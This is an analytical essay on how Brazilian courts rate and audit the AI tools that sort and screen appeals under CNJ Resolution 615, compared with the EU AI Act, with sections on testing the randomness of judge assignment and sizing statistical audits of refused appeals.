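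Most sorting looks low risk on this list. Grouping similar appeals falls under BR1, and matching them to themes falls under BR2. But finding a precedent and applying it can be the same act. Reporting that Theme 810 is relevant to the retired nurse's appeal falls under BR2, while reporting that it governs her appeal falls under AR4. If an office refuses every appeal matched to the theme, she gets the same refusal letter in both cases.

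The fact that an official always signs is a weak argument that nothing a court's software produces is "conclusive". The annex covers software that supports a user in a listed activity as well as software that performs it, so software that helps a judge reach a conclusive judgment is covered. Article 10 also bans any system whose results people cannot review, so if AR4 covered only unreviewable outputs, it would apply to almost nothing a court could lawfully use.

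The court has a better argument under BR5, because the resolution doesn't define a preparatory task and anything done before a judge signs can be described as preparation. A tool that sorts appeals into a pile marked "refuse under Theme 810" prepares the refusal in the same sense that a clerk does.

Article 17 supports the opposite conclusion. It lists what the CNJ's national AI committee must consider when it revises the annex, including whether harmful results are hard to reverse, especially where a system causes significant automatic movement in court cases. Routing causes this kind of movement. Article 17 doesn't bind a court making its own first rating, but under article 9 the court must weigh the possible impact on fundamental rights and the system's potential uses, which should lead it to consider whether harmful results are hard to reverse.

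### What the rating changes

| Duty | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Registration on Sinapses, the CNJ's AI platform | Before use | Before development starts, with an update for each relevant version |
| Checks | Periodic monitoring and review | Regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| Logs | A record that AI produced the output | Also automatic logs of how the system operates, where technically possible, for evaluating accuracy |
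| Impact assessment | Only if the national committee orders one | Required, with public conclusions |
| Private or external language models | Allowed, with conditions | Prohibited |

These come mainly from articles 11, 13, 14 and 24. The last row, from articles 19 and 20, may matter most in practice. A court that rates its admissibility tool as high risk cannot run it on a language model that is private or external to the judiciary. It is unclear whether this rule covers an in-house program built on a supplier's model, which is how many courts would build one. Either way, because the court rates its own tool, it has a strong reason to rate it as low risk.

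Monitoring is also a weaker duty than the word suggests. Article 41 defines it as a simplified set of checks that the system is working regularly and still complies with the resolution. A program could match early retirees' appeals to the wrong theme every month and still count as working regularly.

Some duties apply whatever the rating. The electronic case system must display which AI models it uses and their versions (article 21). The bar, prosecutors and public defenders are entitled to see audit and monitoring reports (article 12). The court must keep the data behind each relevant version of a model for at least a year after replacing it (article 27). The data would help anyone investigating why two versions route appeals differently, but the article doesn't require the court to keep the old model.

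### Who can correct a low rating

The national committee can raise or lower a court's rating, on its own initiative or on request. Its bylaws, the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), require an absolute majority of all voting members to raise a rating, but only a simple majority of those present to lower one. If the committee had ten voting members and six attended, four could lower a rating, but raising one would take all six. An order for an impact assessment also needs an absolute majority if it restricts a court's autonomy.

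This is because Brazilian courts value their autonomy, and a higher rating brings burdens that the committee doesn't bear. But the court has already made the first decision in its own favour. The members most likely to ask for a higher rating, those from the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society, may speak but not vote. The committee's president can dismiss some requests alone, but a request from the bar, prosecutors or public defenders must go to the full committee, which is a useful protection.

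The resolution also requires the committee to write a standard audit protocol and to have every system audited before use and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible". The April 2026 bylaws still list the protocol among the committee's tasks, and the CNJ does not appear to have published one since. Until it does, each court decides what an audit of a high-risk system involves.

### What the committee has done so far

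The committee began by asking the state, federal regional and regional labour courts what AI they had. It wrote to them in November 2025 and gave them ten days to reply, according to its minutes for that month (CNJ (2025)). CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) counts 169 projects, of which 82 are generative, 57 classify or predict, 17 do both and 13 are of other kinds. The letter did not go to the STJ, so the count probably leaves out Logos and that court's grouping tool.

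The committee's December minutes (CNJ (2025)) record 55 projects registered on Sinapses, with most projects unregistered. If the two counts cover the same projects, about a third had met the resolution's simplest duty, registration. Courts had rated most of their projects low risk, and most courts had not yet assessed whether they complied with the resolution, with about three months left to do so. The low ratings may well be right, since many projects transcribe hearings or automate paperwork. But a reader can't tell how many of the 57 classifiers sort cases, or whether anyone outside the court reviewed the ratings.

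In 2026 the CNJ's full council approved the committee's statement on hidden commands (CNJ (2026)), which covers audits and incident response as well as prevention. The related security programme, Proseg-IA, includes a protocol for adversarial audits, which test whether somebody can manipulate a system, according to the CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026). Such audits would help against lawyers who hide text in their filings, but they would not find an appeal filed in good faith that the software had matched to the wrong theme.

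Guidance on prompts could matter more for sorting. A working group was preparing a proposal in November 2025, and the STJ's offices already write and share their own prompts.

### Incidents within 72 hours

Article 42 requires courts to report every adverse event involving AI within 72 hours of identifying it, along with its causes and the corrective measures. An adverse event is an incident that harms the system's operation, data security or the service the court provides, and wrongly refusing appeals surely harms that service.

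However, the time limit starts only when someone identifies the incident. In the earlier example of System B's first update, the panel would correct 45 refusals instead of 15, among about 2,750 challenges. Each of the 45 looks like an ordinary successful challenge, so nobody has a reason to call it an AI incident unless someone counts them. The rule works much better for a crash or a data leak.

### The STF's exemption

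The resolution does not mention the STF and does not bind it. In ADI 3367, decided in 2005, the STF held that the CNJ has no authority over it. The STF's VICTOR and VitórIA, two of the best-known sorting tools in Brazil, are therefore outside these rules unless the court chooses to follow them. The resolution does bind the STJ, as well as the state and federal courts that apply STF themes to appeals before they reach Brasília.

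As a result, a state court that uses software to match the teacher's pension appeal to a theme must register and review that software, but if the appeal reaches the STF and the STF uses software to repeat the match, the CNJ cannot require the STF to register or review its software.

### The EU's list and its exceptions

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 8(a) of Annex III classes as high-risk those systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

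Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list from the high-risk duties. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, must show that the system meets one of four conditions. The two relevant to sorting are that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, or that it performs only a task preparatory to an assessment. The provider decides for itself whether the system qualifies, as a Brazilian court does, and must document that decision and register the system. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies.

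The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these rules to examples from court work, several of which are sorting:

- Identifying the type of case, such as contract or inheritance, is exempt.
- Grouping cases with recurring facts is exempt if the system does nothing else.
- Assigning cases to judges by specialisation and workload is administrative. That may change if the system also assesses whether the court has jurisdiction or whether a single judge can hear the case.
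- Suggesting precedents on the basis of the facts of a case is likely to be high risk.
- Recommending whether a case is admissible is high risk, unless the system makes only technical checks.

The Commission's court examples do not include ranking, but its general remarks cover it: a system that scores or ranks its inputs does more than a narrow procedural task. A court that ranked appeals by their likely value as precedent, as the Swiss researchers proposed, could therefore hardly claim the exception for such tasks. It might still argue that putting urgent cases first is administration and so not on the list. That argument would fail for a ranking by likelihood of error, because estimating whether the lower court was wrong requires assessing facts and law.

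At a court like the STJ, the "technical checks" exception would cover a tool that finds the relevance section required by Law 15.484, but not one that assesses whether the section is adequately reasoned.

### Human review and combined systems

The Commission's draft differs from the Brazilian annex on two points that matter a great deal for sorting.

In Brazil, a system counts as low risk under BR1 or BR2 only if humans supervise it. In the EU draft, human supervision does not affect whether a system is on the high-risk list, and a provider cannot get an exemption just by adding a person at the end. A recommendation on admissibility therefore stays high risk even if court staff review it later. The EU's approach is safer because a clerk may not catch a rare wrong refusal, but Brazil's gives courts a reason to keep people involved.

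The other difference is that the draft requires providers to classify components as one system if they jointly influence a decision. In the Commission's example, which is close to what an overloaded court would want, software groups claims by their facts, finds similar past decisions and prepares text for the new one. Grouping alone would be exempt, but the combination is high risk. Resolution 615 has no equivalent rule, and BR5 comes close to the opposite by defining preparation for a high-risk task as low risk. A Brazilian court could register a theme matcher under BR2 and a drafting assistant under BR4, which covers supporting texts that a judge supervises. Both tools would be low risk, although together they would do much of what AR4 describes.

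### Draft guidelines and a later start

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to finish by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

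One of the draft's readings could well come before that court. Point 8(a) uses "and" to join researching and interpreting facts and law with applying the law to the facts. The Commission reads these as alternatives, so either is enough. On a literal reading, a tool that found precedents without suggesting how they apply would not be on the list. The Commission's reading suits the Act's purpose better, because a judge who receives the wrong precedent is likely to apply it, but a court defending its tool could argue for the literal reading.

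The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley dates that law to 24 July 2026. For the systems in Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The briefing gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by that October.

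Systems already in service before the start date may have longer to comply. As passed in 2024, the Act applies to them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amending law also clarified this grace period. A court that installs a classifier in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have until August 2030, even if the law the court applies changes in the meantime.

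### Two tools under both sets of rules

Suppose a Brazilian state court and a supreme court in an EU country each receive the nurse's appeal, and each can choose between two tools. The first tool tags the appeal with a theme, and a clerk confirms the tag. The second puts the appeal in a queue for the standard refusal under that theme, and an official signs the refusals.

| | Tags the appeal with a theme | Queues the appeal for refusal |
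|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Low risk (BR2) | Disputed: high risk under AR4, low risk if the court calls it preparation under BR5 |
| EU, May 2026 draft | Exempt if the tag is only a subject; probably high risk if it names a precedent | High risk, with no exception |

The EU's treatment of the tagging tool depends on what the tag means. "Public debt, interest" is a type of case, but "Theme 810" identifies a precedent that would decide the case, and the tool chose it by reading what the nurse wrote. The draft treats a program as a search engine if it only looks up precedents by keyword or general area of law. A provider might claim that a word-counting classifier does no more than that, but a clerk who sees "Theme 810" on the file takes it as an answer, not as one result of a search for "interest".

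Brazil rates the same tool as low risk. Requiring a full audit of every program that finds precedents would be a heavy burden on a small state court, and the low rating is defensible if the clerk really compares her appeal with the theme. It is much less so if the clerk confirms 300 tags in an afternoon. BR2 assumes supervision, so the rating would be the same in both offices until someone challenged that supervision.

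In Brazil, AR4 fits the queue better because the tool has in effect concluded that the theme applies to the nurse's facts and that she should lose, leaving the official only to agree. If the court nevertheless rates the queue as low risk under BR5, it avoids the impact assessment and the regular audits, and the national committee would need an absolute majority to change the rating.

The EU result is clearer, but it depends on what the provider intends the system for. A court might buy a general assistant for searching files, and a clerk might then write a prompt that sorts appeals into "admit" and "refuse". Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high risk takes on the provider's duties. The clerk is unlikely to know this. A court that lets each office write its own prompts, as the STJ does, would have to check them to know which rules apply.

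### Policies elsewhere

Other courts' policies are mostly about judges using chatbots, and bear on sorting only indirectly. The most relevant document, the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, calls for parties to be told clearly if AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and to have a right to object so that a court hears the case directly. This would help the nurse more than most of the duties above, because she could ask for a person before the refusal instead of contesting it afterwards. However, the charter is not binding, and if every appellant objected, the court would be as overloaded as before.

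UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts include auditability and human oversight among their principles. Colombia's Constitutional Court held in ruling T-323 of 2024 that AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, but accepted it for administrative and document work. PretorIA falls within the permitted uses as long as it only labels rulings.

In India, the Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for the district courts below it bars the use of AI to reach findings or decide on relief, orders or judgments. A refusal queue would be hard to reconcile with this ban. The guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts AI for summaries and administrative tasks but advises against it for legal research and analysis. Matching an appeal to a precedent is legal analysis, but the guidance was written for individual judges, not for a court's own sorting system.

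### Which rules require a new test, or any check on outcomes

The table below omits purely advisory policies. For the EU, it uses the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027.

| | After a software update | After a change in the law | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, all systems | Check compatibility with fundamental rights (art. 5) | Nothing specific | Report the results intended and achieved (art. 39) |
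| Brazil, low risk | Review whether the rating still fits (art. 11) | The same review | Nothing further |
| Brazil, high risk | Update the documentation (art. 13); regular audits | Regular audits, at no fixed interval | Logs for evaluating accuracy (art. 13) |
| EU, high risk | New conformity assessment if the change is substantial (Art. 43) | General monitoring of performance (Art. 72) | The same monitoring |
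| EU, exempt | None of these duties | None of these duties | None of these duties |

Brazil's article 5 comes closest to requiring courts to re-test every sorting tool, because it expressly covers updates and retraining. It requires a check that the system remains compatible with fundamental rights. A careful court could meet this requirement by running the old and new versions on the same appeals and reading the ones that changed route, but a court could also meet it by writing a memorandum without making that comparison.

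A change in the law is harder to catch than a change in the software. When the classifier in the earlier example kept matching early retirees to a theme that no longer covered them, its software had not changed, so neither Brazil's rule on updates nor the EU's requirement for a new conformity assessment would apply. Brazil's review of low-risk systems also covers changes in context, which should include a new ruling, but reviewers would check only whether the system is still low risk. The classifier would still qualify because it is still finding precedents, and the wrong matches would continue.

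The EU's monitoring duty is stronger here. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and Article 15 requires the system to stay appropriately accurate. But unless someone had labelled recent appeals under the new ruling, this monitoring would not reveal that a system was misrouting a fifth of a theme's appeals.

Article 39 of Brazil's resolution requires courts to publish the intended and actual results of using a system, along with its performance and the risk of errors. The rule is good, but a court can satisfy it with poor evidence because the resolution doesn't define "result". For example, a court whose stated aim was a smaller backlog can report that its backlog shrank. Article 8 goes further by requiring continuous validation, auditing or monitoring of the system's decisions, and periodic reports on its effect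 on fair, impartial and efficient judgment. But it mainly addresses discrimination, so a program that wrongly refuses appeals from every group at the same rate might pass.

None of these provisions expressly requires a court to have a lawyer read a sample of the appeals its software screened out. In Brazil, the national committee could add such a requirement without a new resolution, because articles 16 and 41 already let it decide how audits are done.

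## Checking outcomes: audits done so far and how to design one

An auditor can examine a court's paperwork, its software or its outcomes. Auditing the paperwork means checking whether the court has registered the system, rated its risk and written the required reports. Auditing the software means inspecting the code and training data, or testing the program on sample files. Auditing the outcomes means finding out what happened to the cases the system routed.

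In an earlier example, a classifier kept matching some retired teachers' appeals to a theme that no longer covered them. The court had registered the classifier, which ran as its engineers built it and scored 100% on the old test set, so it could pass the first two audits. But one match in five was wrong. A lawyer who read 14 randomly chosen matches would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

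### What the STF disclosed about VICTOR

Coelho's master's dissertation, *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2025), made the most direct attempt to find out how VICTOR performs. Coelho emailed the STF 11 questions in May 2025. After two reminders, the court told him to send them to its ombudsman's office, and he received answers from the technology department on 11 June.

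According to the answers, VICTOR was in full use in June 2025 and the University of Brasília no longer worked on it. The court put VICTOR's accuracy at around 90% for the most frequent themes and said the figure varies by theme. It did not explain what the 90% measures. If it is the share of suggestions that staff accept, it has the same weakness as an override rate.

The court also disclosed that VICTOR automatically stops suggesting themes that rarely come up. This is a sensible precaution, since a program with few examples of a theme is likely to match it badly, but it means VICTOR's output can change without anyone editing the system. A clerk who sees no suggestion needs to know whether VICTOR found no match or has switched the theme off.

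When Coelho asked about audits, the court replied that it stores VICTOR's outputs and could open the code if its senior management ordered it to. The court does not regularly report VICTOR's strengths and failures because, it says, the tool only makes suggestions. Coelho objects that the staff who check the suggestions can also be wrong, and that nobody outside the court knows who they are or how long the outputs are kept.

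This is a good objection, and the stored outputs would partly answer it. The court could compare each suggestion with the theme that staff recorded and with the judge's eventual ruling. That would show which themes staff correct most often and how many corrections only a judge made, though it would miss errors that nobody noticed.

Other reviews have relied on information that courts chose to supply. FGV (2025), a report from a Brazilian research and teaching foundation, checked AI systems at the STF, the STJ and three other courts against Resolution 332, an earlier set of CNJ rules on AI. It used information from the courts, so it is closest to a paperwork audit. *A inteligência artificial e critérios para o controle jurisdicional* (Magami Junior, 2025) reported in August 2025 that no information was yet available to assess the results of the AI filters for appeals at the STF and the STJ.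 PretorIA's outside reviewers in Colombia had no accuracy figure either.

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (Tribunal de Contas da União) has audited the courts' electronic case-file system and found that it was fragmented and had problems with efficiency and governance. The audit did not cover AI. It is unclear whether anyone has audited Sinapses, the CNJ's AI platform, or published an impact report on the sorting tools registered there.

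### Testing panel assignment in US appeals courts

Research on how courts assign judges shows that outsiders can audit routing without seeing any code. Most US federal appeals go to panels of three judges, and lawyers and scholars had long assumed that courts form these panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015) tested this in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, using five years of court calendars from all 12 regional circuits, which covered more than 10,000 panels and over 775 judges.

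They needed a trait that was easy to observe, and chose whether a Republican president had appointed the judge. For each circuit, a program randomly formed as many panels as the court had, picking each judge in proportion to their actual share of sittings. One run for the D.C. Circuit produced 510 panels, of which 11 had no Republican appointee, 102 had one, 271 had two and 126 had three. The program repeated this 100,000 times to find the average number of each type of panel.

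A chi-squared test then measured the gap between the real panels and the simulated average:

χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected

In the article's illustration, the simulation predicts 100 panels of each type, but the court has 75, 125, 125 and 75. Each type contributes 25²/100, or 6.25, for a total of 25. Chance would produce a total that large less than one time in a thousand.

Panels in the D.C., Second, Eighth and Ninth Circuits looked nonrandom. Chilton and Levy used a lenient threshold, counting a circuit as nonrandom if chance would produce so large a gap less than 10% of the time. At that threshold, about one of the 12 circuits would fail by chance. The probability that four or more would is about 2.6%, consistent with the article's claim of roughly 97% confidence that chance doesn't explain the result. The gaps may still be small, since a difference of a few panels can be enough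 to fail the test.

Chilton and Levy do not suspect the courts of anything improper. Clerks space out sittings, work around holidays and accommodate semi-retired judges, and any of these can upset the balance. Levy's follow-up article, *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, contains the closest thing to a response from the courts. It draws on interviews with 35 judges and senior administrators at five circuits and argues that there can be valid reasons to depart from randomness. Its abstract, quoted in the blog post *Are panels really random?* (2017), calls strictly random selection "a myth". In many instances, the courts could not in practice have drawn their panels at random.

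Deliberate steering has also happened. *How fair are appellate panel selections*, an article by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, reports that in the 1960s the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit arranged panels with at least two liberal judges so that the court would enforce desegregation. A test like Chilton and Levy's could detect such a pattern, but it could not show whether a chief judge had arranged it or a holiday rota had happened to produce it.

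### The STF's draw of reporting judges

At the STF, a computer draws the reporting judge, who takes charge of a case and strongly influences how it proceeds. Belisário (2018), a journalist for Agência Pública, collected the published results of 589,455 assignments made between 2007 and 2017. The totals were fairly even across the court's 11 seats, and he found no large discrepancies within the 35 classes of case. About 8% of cases went without a draw to a judge who already had a related one.

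Similar case totals across judges are weak evidence of random assignment. If the court assigned cases in strict rotation, the totals would be even, but anyone could predict the next judge. And if someone steered three important cases out of half a million, the totals would not noticeably change.

Uneven totals can also have a legitimate cause. In late 2015, Justice Edson Fachin received an average of 41 cases a day, while Luiz Fux received 30 and Marco Aurélio 26. Fachin's seat had been empty for almost a year, and his predecessor had been excluded from the draw while president of the court. The program was probably giving Fachin extra cases to make up for those the seat had missed. An auditor who knew the results but not this compensation rule would have raised a false alarm.

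The STF missed the legal deadline for answering Belisário's information request, and its press office declined to comment. Later in 2018, the court invited a University of Brasília team to evaluate the draw. In 2019, a law and statistics journal published a formal statistical study, *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern).

In an interview for IRIS's *Inside the Brazilian Supreme Court's distribution of processes* (2018), Henrique Araújo Costa, a member of the Brasília team, said there was "nothing wrong" with the draw. The team was more cautious in its written opinion, where it said the work had not gone far enough to attest to the system's reliability (quoted in Abeni and Lins, *Sistema de sorteio justo, rastreável e auditável para aplicações legais*, 2020).

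The two sides also disagreed about what the team had seen. Costa described a secure room where the team could look at the code and ask questions. The STF's commission replied that the team had chosen not to have effective access to the code, and rejected the recommendation to publish it. According to IRIS, the court had no complete documentation of the software. The team's most useful proposal for checking outcomes was that the court release data on both the preparation of cases and the draw, in a form anyone could analyse.

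Much of the routing happens before the draw. Staff first record the type of case, its subjects and any senior officials involved, and the Presidency validates these details (Peixoto, 2026, *Saiba como é feito sorteio no STF que define o relator*). In October 2026 the court closed a way around the draw. The Presidency must now validate new requests from people who are not parties to a case before they reach a reporting judge, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Fachin atende a pedido de Kassio e cria regra para evitar escolha* (2026). Testing the draw for randomness would not have revealed this route, because requests that took it bypassed the draw.

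### Poland's dispute over the code

Poland's Ministry of Justice has used a program called SLPS to assign judges to cases since January 2018. According to Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021), the media reported that SLPS had picked the same judge several times for politically sensitive trials of the same person. Some judges also complained of receiving far more cases than their colleagues, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland*.

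Most of the effort went into finding out how the program works. After a four-year lawsuit, the foundation obtained a description of the algorithm's rules, but a court refused to release the source code for security reasons, according to Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined the project and found that defects and missing functions had kept the ministry from achieving its aim of random and even allocation, according to a passage quoted in DELab's *The Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*.

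The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, wrote in an undated summary that nobody had investigated the system quantitatively. A test would not have been hard to design. In a court with 20 equally available judges, the chance that three separate draws all pick the same judge is 1 in 400. But if 10,000 people each have three cases, about 25 of them will get the same judge all three times by chance. The tester would have to choose which cases to examine before looking at the results, because a newspaper will report the 25 and ignore the rest.

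On 15 October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court can still be an independent tribunal established by law when SLPS has picked the judge after an earlier judge asked to leave the case, even if the new judge cannot challenge the assignment. The system must follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, written before the judgment, points out that a fair draw can hide an unfair decision to remove the first judge. A check on sorting can likewise miss unfair decisions if it begins after staff have set some files aside.

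The Polish government has reduced the program's role. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) reports that court chairmen may now choose two of the three judges on a panel. The headline overstates the change, because the justice minister said the program would still draw the reporting judge (300Polityka, *Żurek*, 2025).

### Drawing the sample and rereading it

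Auditors can check random assignment against the results that probability theory predicts. To audit sorting, people have to read files and judge how many appeals deserve full review, because no formula predicts that number.

The court first has to define which appeals count as screened out. At the STF, an obvious group is the appeals that the president refuses before any reporting judge receives them. Lira and colleagues list the grounds for refusal, which include lateness, unpaid fees, a missing section on general repercussion, and a question that the court has already held has no general repercussion. A computer can recheck most dates and payments, so the lawyers' time is better spent on refusals that depend on what an appeal argues.

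The court should then draw the sample at random, using a method that outsiders can verify so that nobody can accuse it of picking easy files. Abeni and Lins designed a traceable draw for legal uses of this kind. The best time to draw the sample is after an official has signed the refusals but before they become final. If the court drew it earlier, staff might take more care with the sampled files than with the rest. If the court waited until the refusals were final, it might find a wrongly refused appeal too late to correct the mistake easily.

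Two lawyers then route each appeal afresh, without seeing the program's label, the refusal or each other's answer. If every appeal in the sample had been refused, the lawyers would soon guess this and might lean toward the same decision. The court should therefore mix in perhaps 150 appeals that the program flagged for full review.

### How many files to read

In the earlier example, a software update cut System B's recall from 90% to 70%, and the share of screened-out appeals that deserved full review rose from 0.55% to 1.63%. Suppose the court wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If p₀ is the old share and p₁ the new one, the usual normal approximation gives the number of files as:

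n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The answer is 447, or about 450 files. But the approximation is unreliable when errors are this rare, and exact binomial probabilities are less favourable:

| Files read | Errors needed for an alarm | Risk of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% | 41% |
| 450 | 6 | 4.0% | 74% |
| 560 | 7 | 3.7% | 81% |
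| 1,000 | 11 | 2.5% | 93% |

The court therefore needs about 560 files, roughly 0.1% of the STJ's yearly intake. A court with twice as many cases would need hardly any more.

These figures assume that the court already knows the old rate of 0.55%. A court that has never measured it would have to estimate it from a second sample. By the same approximation, that would take about 1,140 files from before the change and 1,140 from after, or roughly 1,300 from each with an exact test. This is a good reason to take the first sample before anything changes.

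A sample that can detect a tripling of errors still gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the lawyers find nine errors in 560 files after the update, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.7% to 3.0%. System B's recall could then be from about 44% to 87%.

### When the readers are wrong

The figures in the table also hold only if the readers make no mistakes. The lawyers might instead perform like the clerks in the earlier example, who recognise 90% of deserving appeals and wrongly mark 5% of the others as deserving. One such reader would mark about 31 of the 560 files before the update and 36 after it. Most of these marks would be mistakes, which would make the rise hard to detect.

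If the court counts only appeals that both readers mark, and the readers make mistakes independently, it can expect to count about four before the update and nine after. With 560 files, it would have about a 65% chance of detecting the rise. It would need at least 760 files to get back to 80%.

The court should publish how often the readers disagree. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two of these clerks would agree on 90% of a normal intake, but their kappa would be only 0.41. With a value that low, the court should clarify its instructions before blaming the software.

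Readers' standards can also shift over time. To guard against this, the court can shuffle together files from before and after the change and give them to the same readers. If the law has changed in between, each file needs a note of the rules that applied to it.

### Checking an update or a new ruling

The court can find some problems with far less reading, because it often knows which appeals to check. Before an update, lawyers need to read only the stored appeals that the old and new versions route differently. In the System B example, there could be as few as 100 of these, all deserving appeals that the new version would screen out. A lawyer would see the problem within the first few files. This comparison misses appeals that both versions get wrong, so the court still needs a general sample from time to time.

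After a ruling that narrows a theme, the lawyers can read only the appeals matched to that theme. Fourteen files were enough in the retired teachers' case because the ruling affected a fifth of the appeals. If it had affected only one in 50, they would have needed about 150 files for the same chance of finding a mistake.

### Publishing by theme and type of litigant

Results for the whole court can hide a serious problem for a small group. If 5% of the screened-out appeals come from people without lawyers, a sample of 560 will contain about 28 of them. Even if the audit finds no errors among those 28, the group's error rate could still be as high as 10%. The court can draw extra files from such groups and give those files less weight in the overall figure, or combine several years of samples.

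Publishing many results at once also produces false alarms. A court that tested each of VICTOR's 28 named themes separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, should expect one or two alarms even if nothing had changed. It could treat a first alarm as a reason to draw a new sample from that theme. The published table should give the number of files behind each percentage, because two errors in ten files are much weaker evidence of a 20% error rate than 40 in 200.

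### Objections to the check

Reading a sample of 760 screened-out appeals and 150 flagged ones twice each requires 1,820 readings. At half an hour per reading, the VICTOR team's estimate for sorting a case by hand, that is 910 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. If a proper reading takes two hours, the work would occupy two people for a year. That would be a significant burden for a small court but a modest one for the STJ, which took on up to 350 temporary judges. The audit would also be useful for more than measurement if the court corrected the errors it found.

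**Judicial independence.** Judges could fairly object if a ministry or a rival institution chose the files and graded their refusals. The court can avoid this by appointing the readers itself, perhaps retired judges or staff from other offices, and publishing totals without judges' names. Colleagues may be lenient, however. An outside statistician could check how the files were drawn and verify the arithmetic without giving an opinion on any appeal. Outsiders can also do some checks without the court's cooperation by using published records, as Belisário did and as Chilton and Levy did.

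**Confidentiality.** Appeals can contain medical records, family disputes and sealed criminal evidence, so the readers need to be people the court already trusts with such files. Publishing results by theme and type of litigant is riskier, because a table entry for one unrepresented prisoner under a rare theme might identify him. The court can merge small groups, but this hides the separate results for the litigants about whom least is known.

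The hardest objection is that there may be no agreed right answer. If two competent lawyers disagree about whether an appeal deserves full review, it is doubtful that the software made an error by refusing it. The court can partly meet this objection by publishing two figures for refused appeals, one for those that both lawyers would have sent to a judge and one for those on which they disagreed. If the first figure triples after an update, disagreement about borderline cases probably doesn't explain the rise. If only the second rises, the software now treats doubtful appeals more harshly, and the judges can decide whether they want that.

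The objection is stronger in Colombia, where nobody has a right to have a tutela selected and the court's criteria have no fixed weights. Readers there could still record whether a file met one of the published criteria, such as urgency or a new subject, and whether anyone on the selection staff had opened it.

### Cheaper signals and their biases

The easiest signal to obtain is the success rate of internal appeals against refusals. In the System B example, 30% of litigants contest their refusals whether or not they have a good case, so when the error rate triples, the success rate does too, from 0.55% to 1.63%. The STJ's single figure of 98.47% of refusals upheld cannot show such a change, but a monthly series might.

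The series is only reliable if litigants and judges behave as before. If the panel becomes busier after the update and corrects only one error in three, the success rate stays at 0.55%. If the court starts fining people for hopeless challenges, those with weak cases may give up, which would raise the rate even though the sorting has not changed. The rate is also available only after the panel has decided the challenges. A court could use it to decide when to draw a sample, but a steady rate does not justify skipping one.

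Auditors can also take appeals that succeeded in the past and run them through the current system as if they were new. Judges have already found that these appeals had merit, so nobody needs to reread them unless the law has changed. If the system screens one out, it has probably made an error. But all of these appeals got past an earlier filter, so auditors learn little from them about the kinds of appeal that the court has always missed.

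A court could also have a different language model read every screened-out appeal and pass on to lawyers only those it would have sent to a judge. This would find many more errors per hour of human reading than a random sample, because so few screened-out appeals deserve review. But two models trained on similar text may overlook the same unusual argument, so the lawyers would also need to read a random sample of the appeals that both models rejected.
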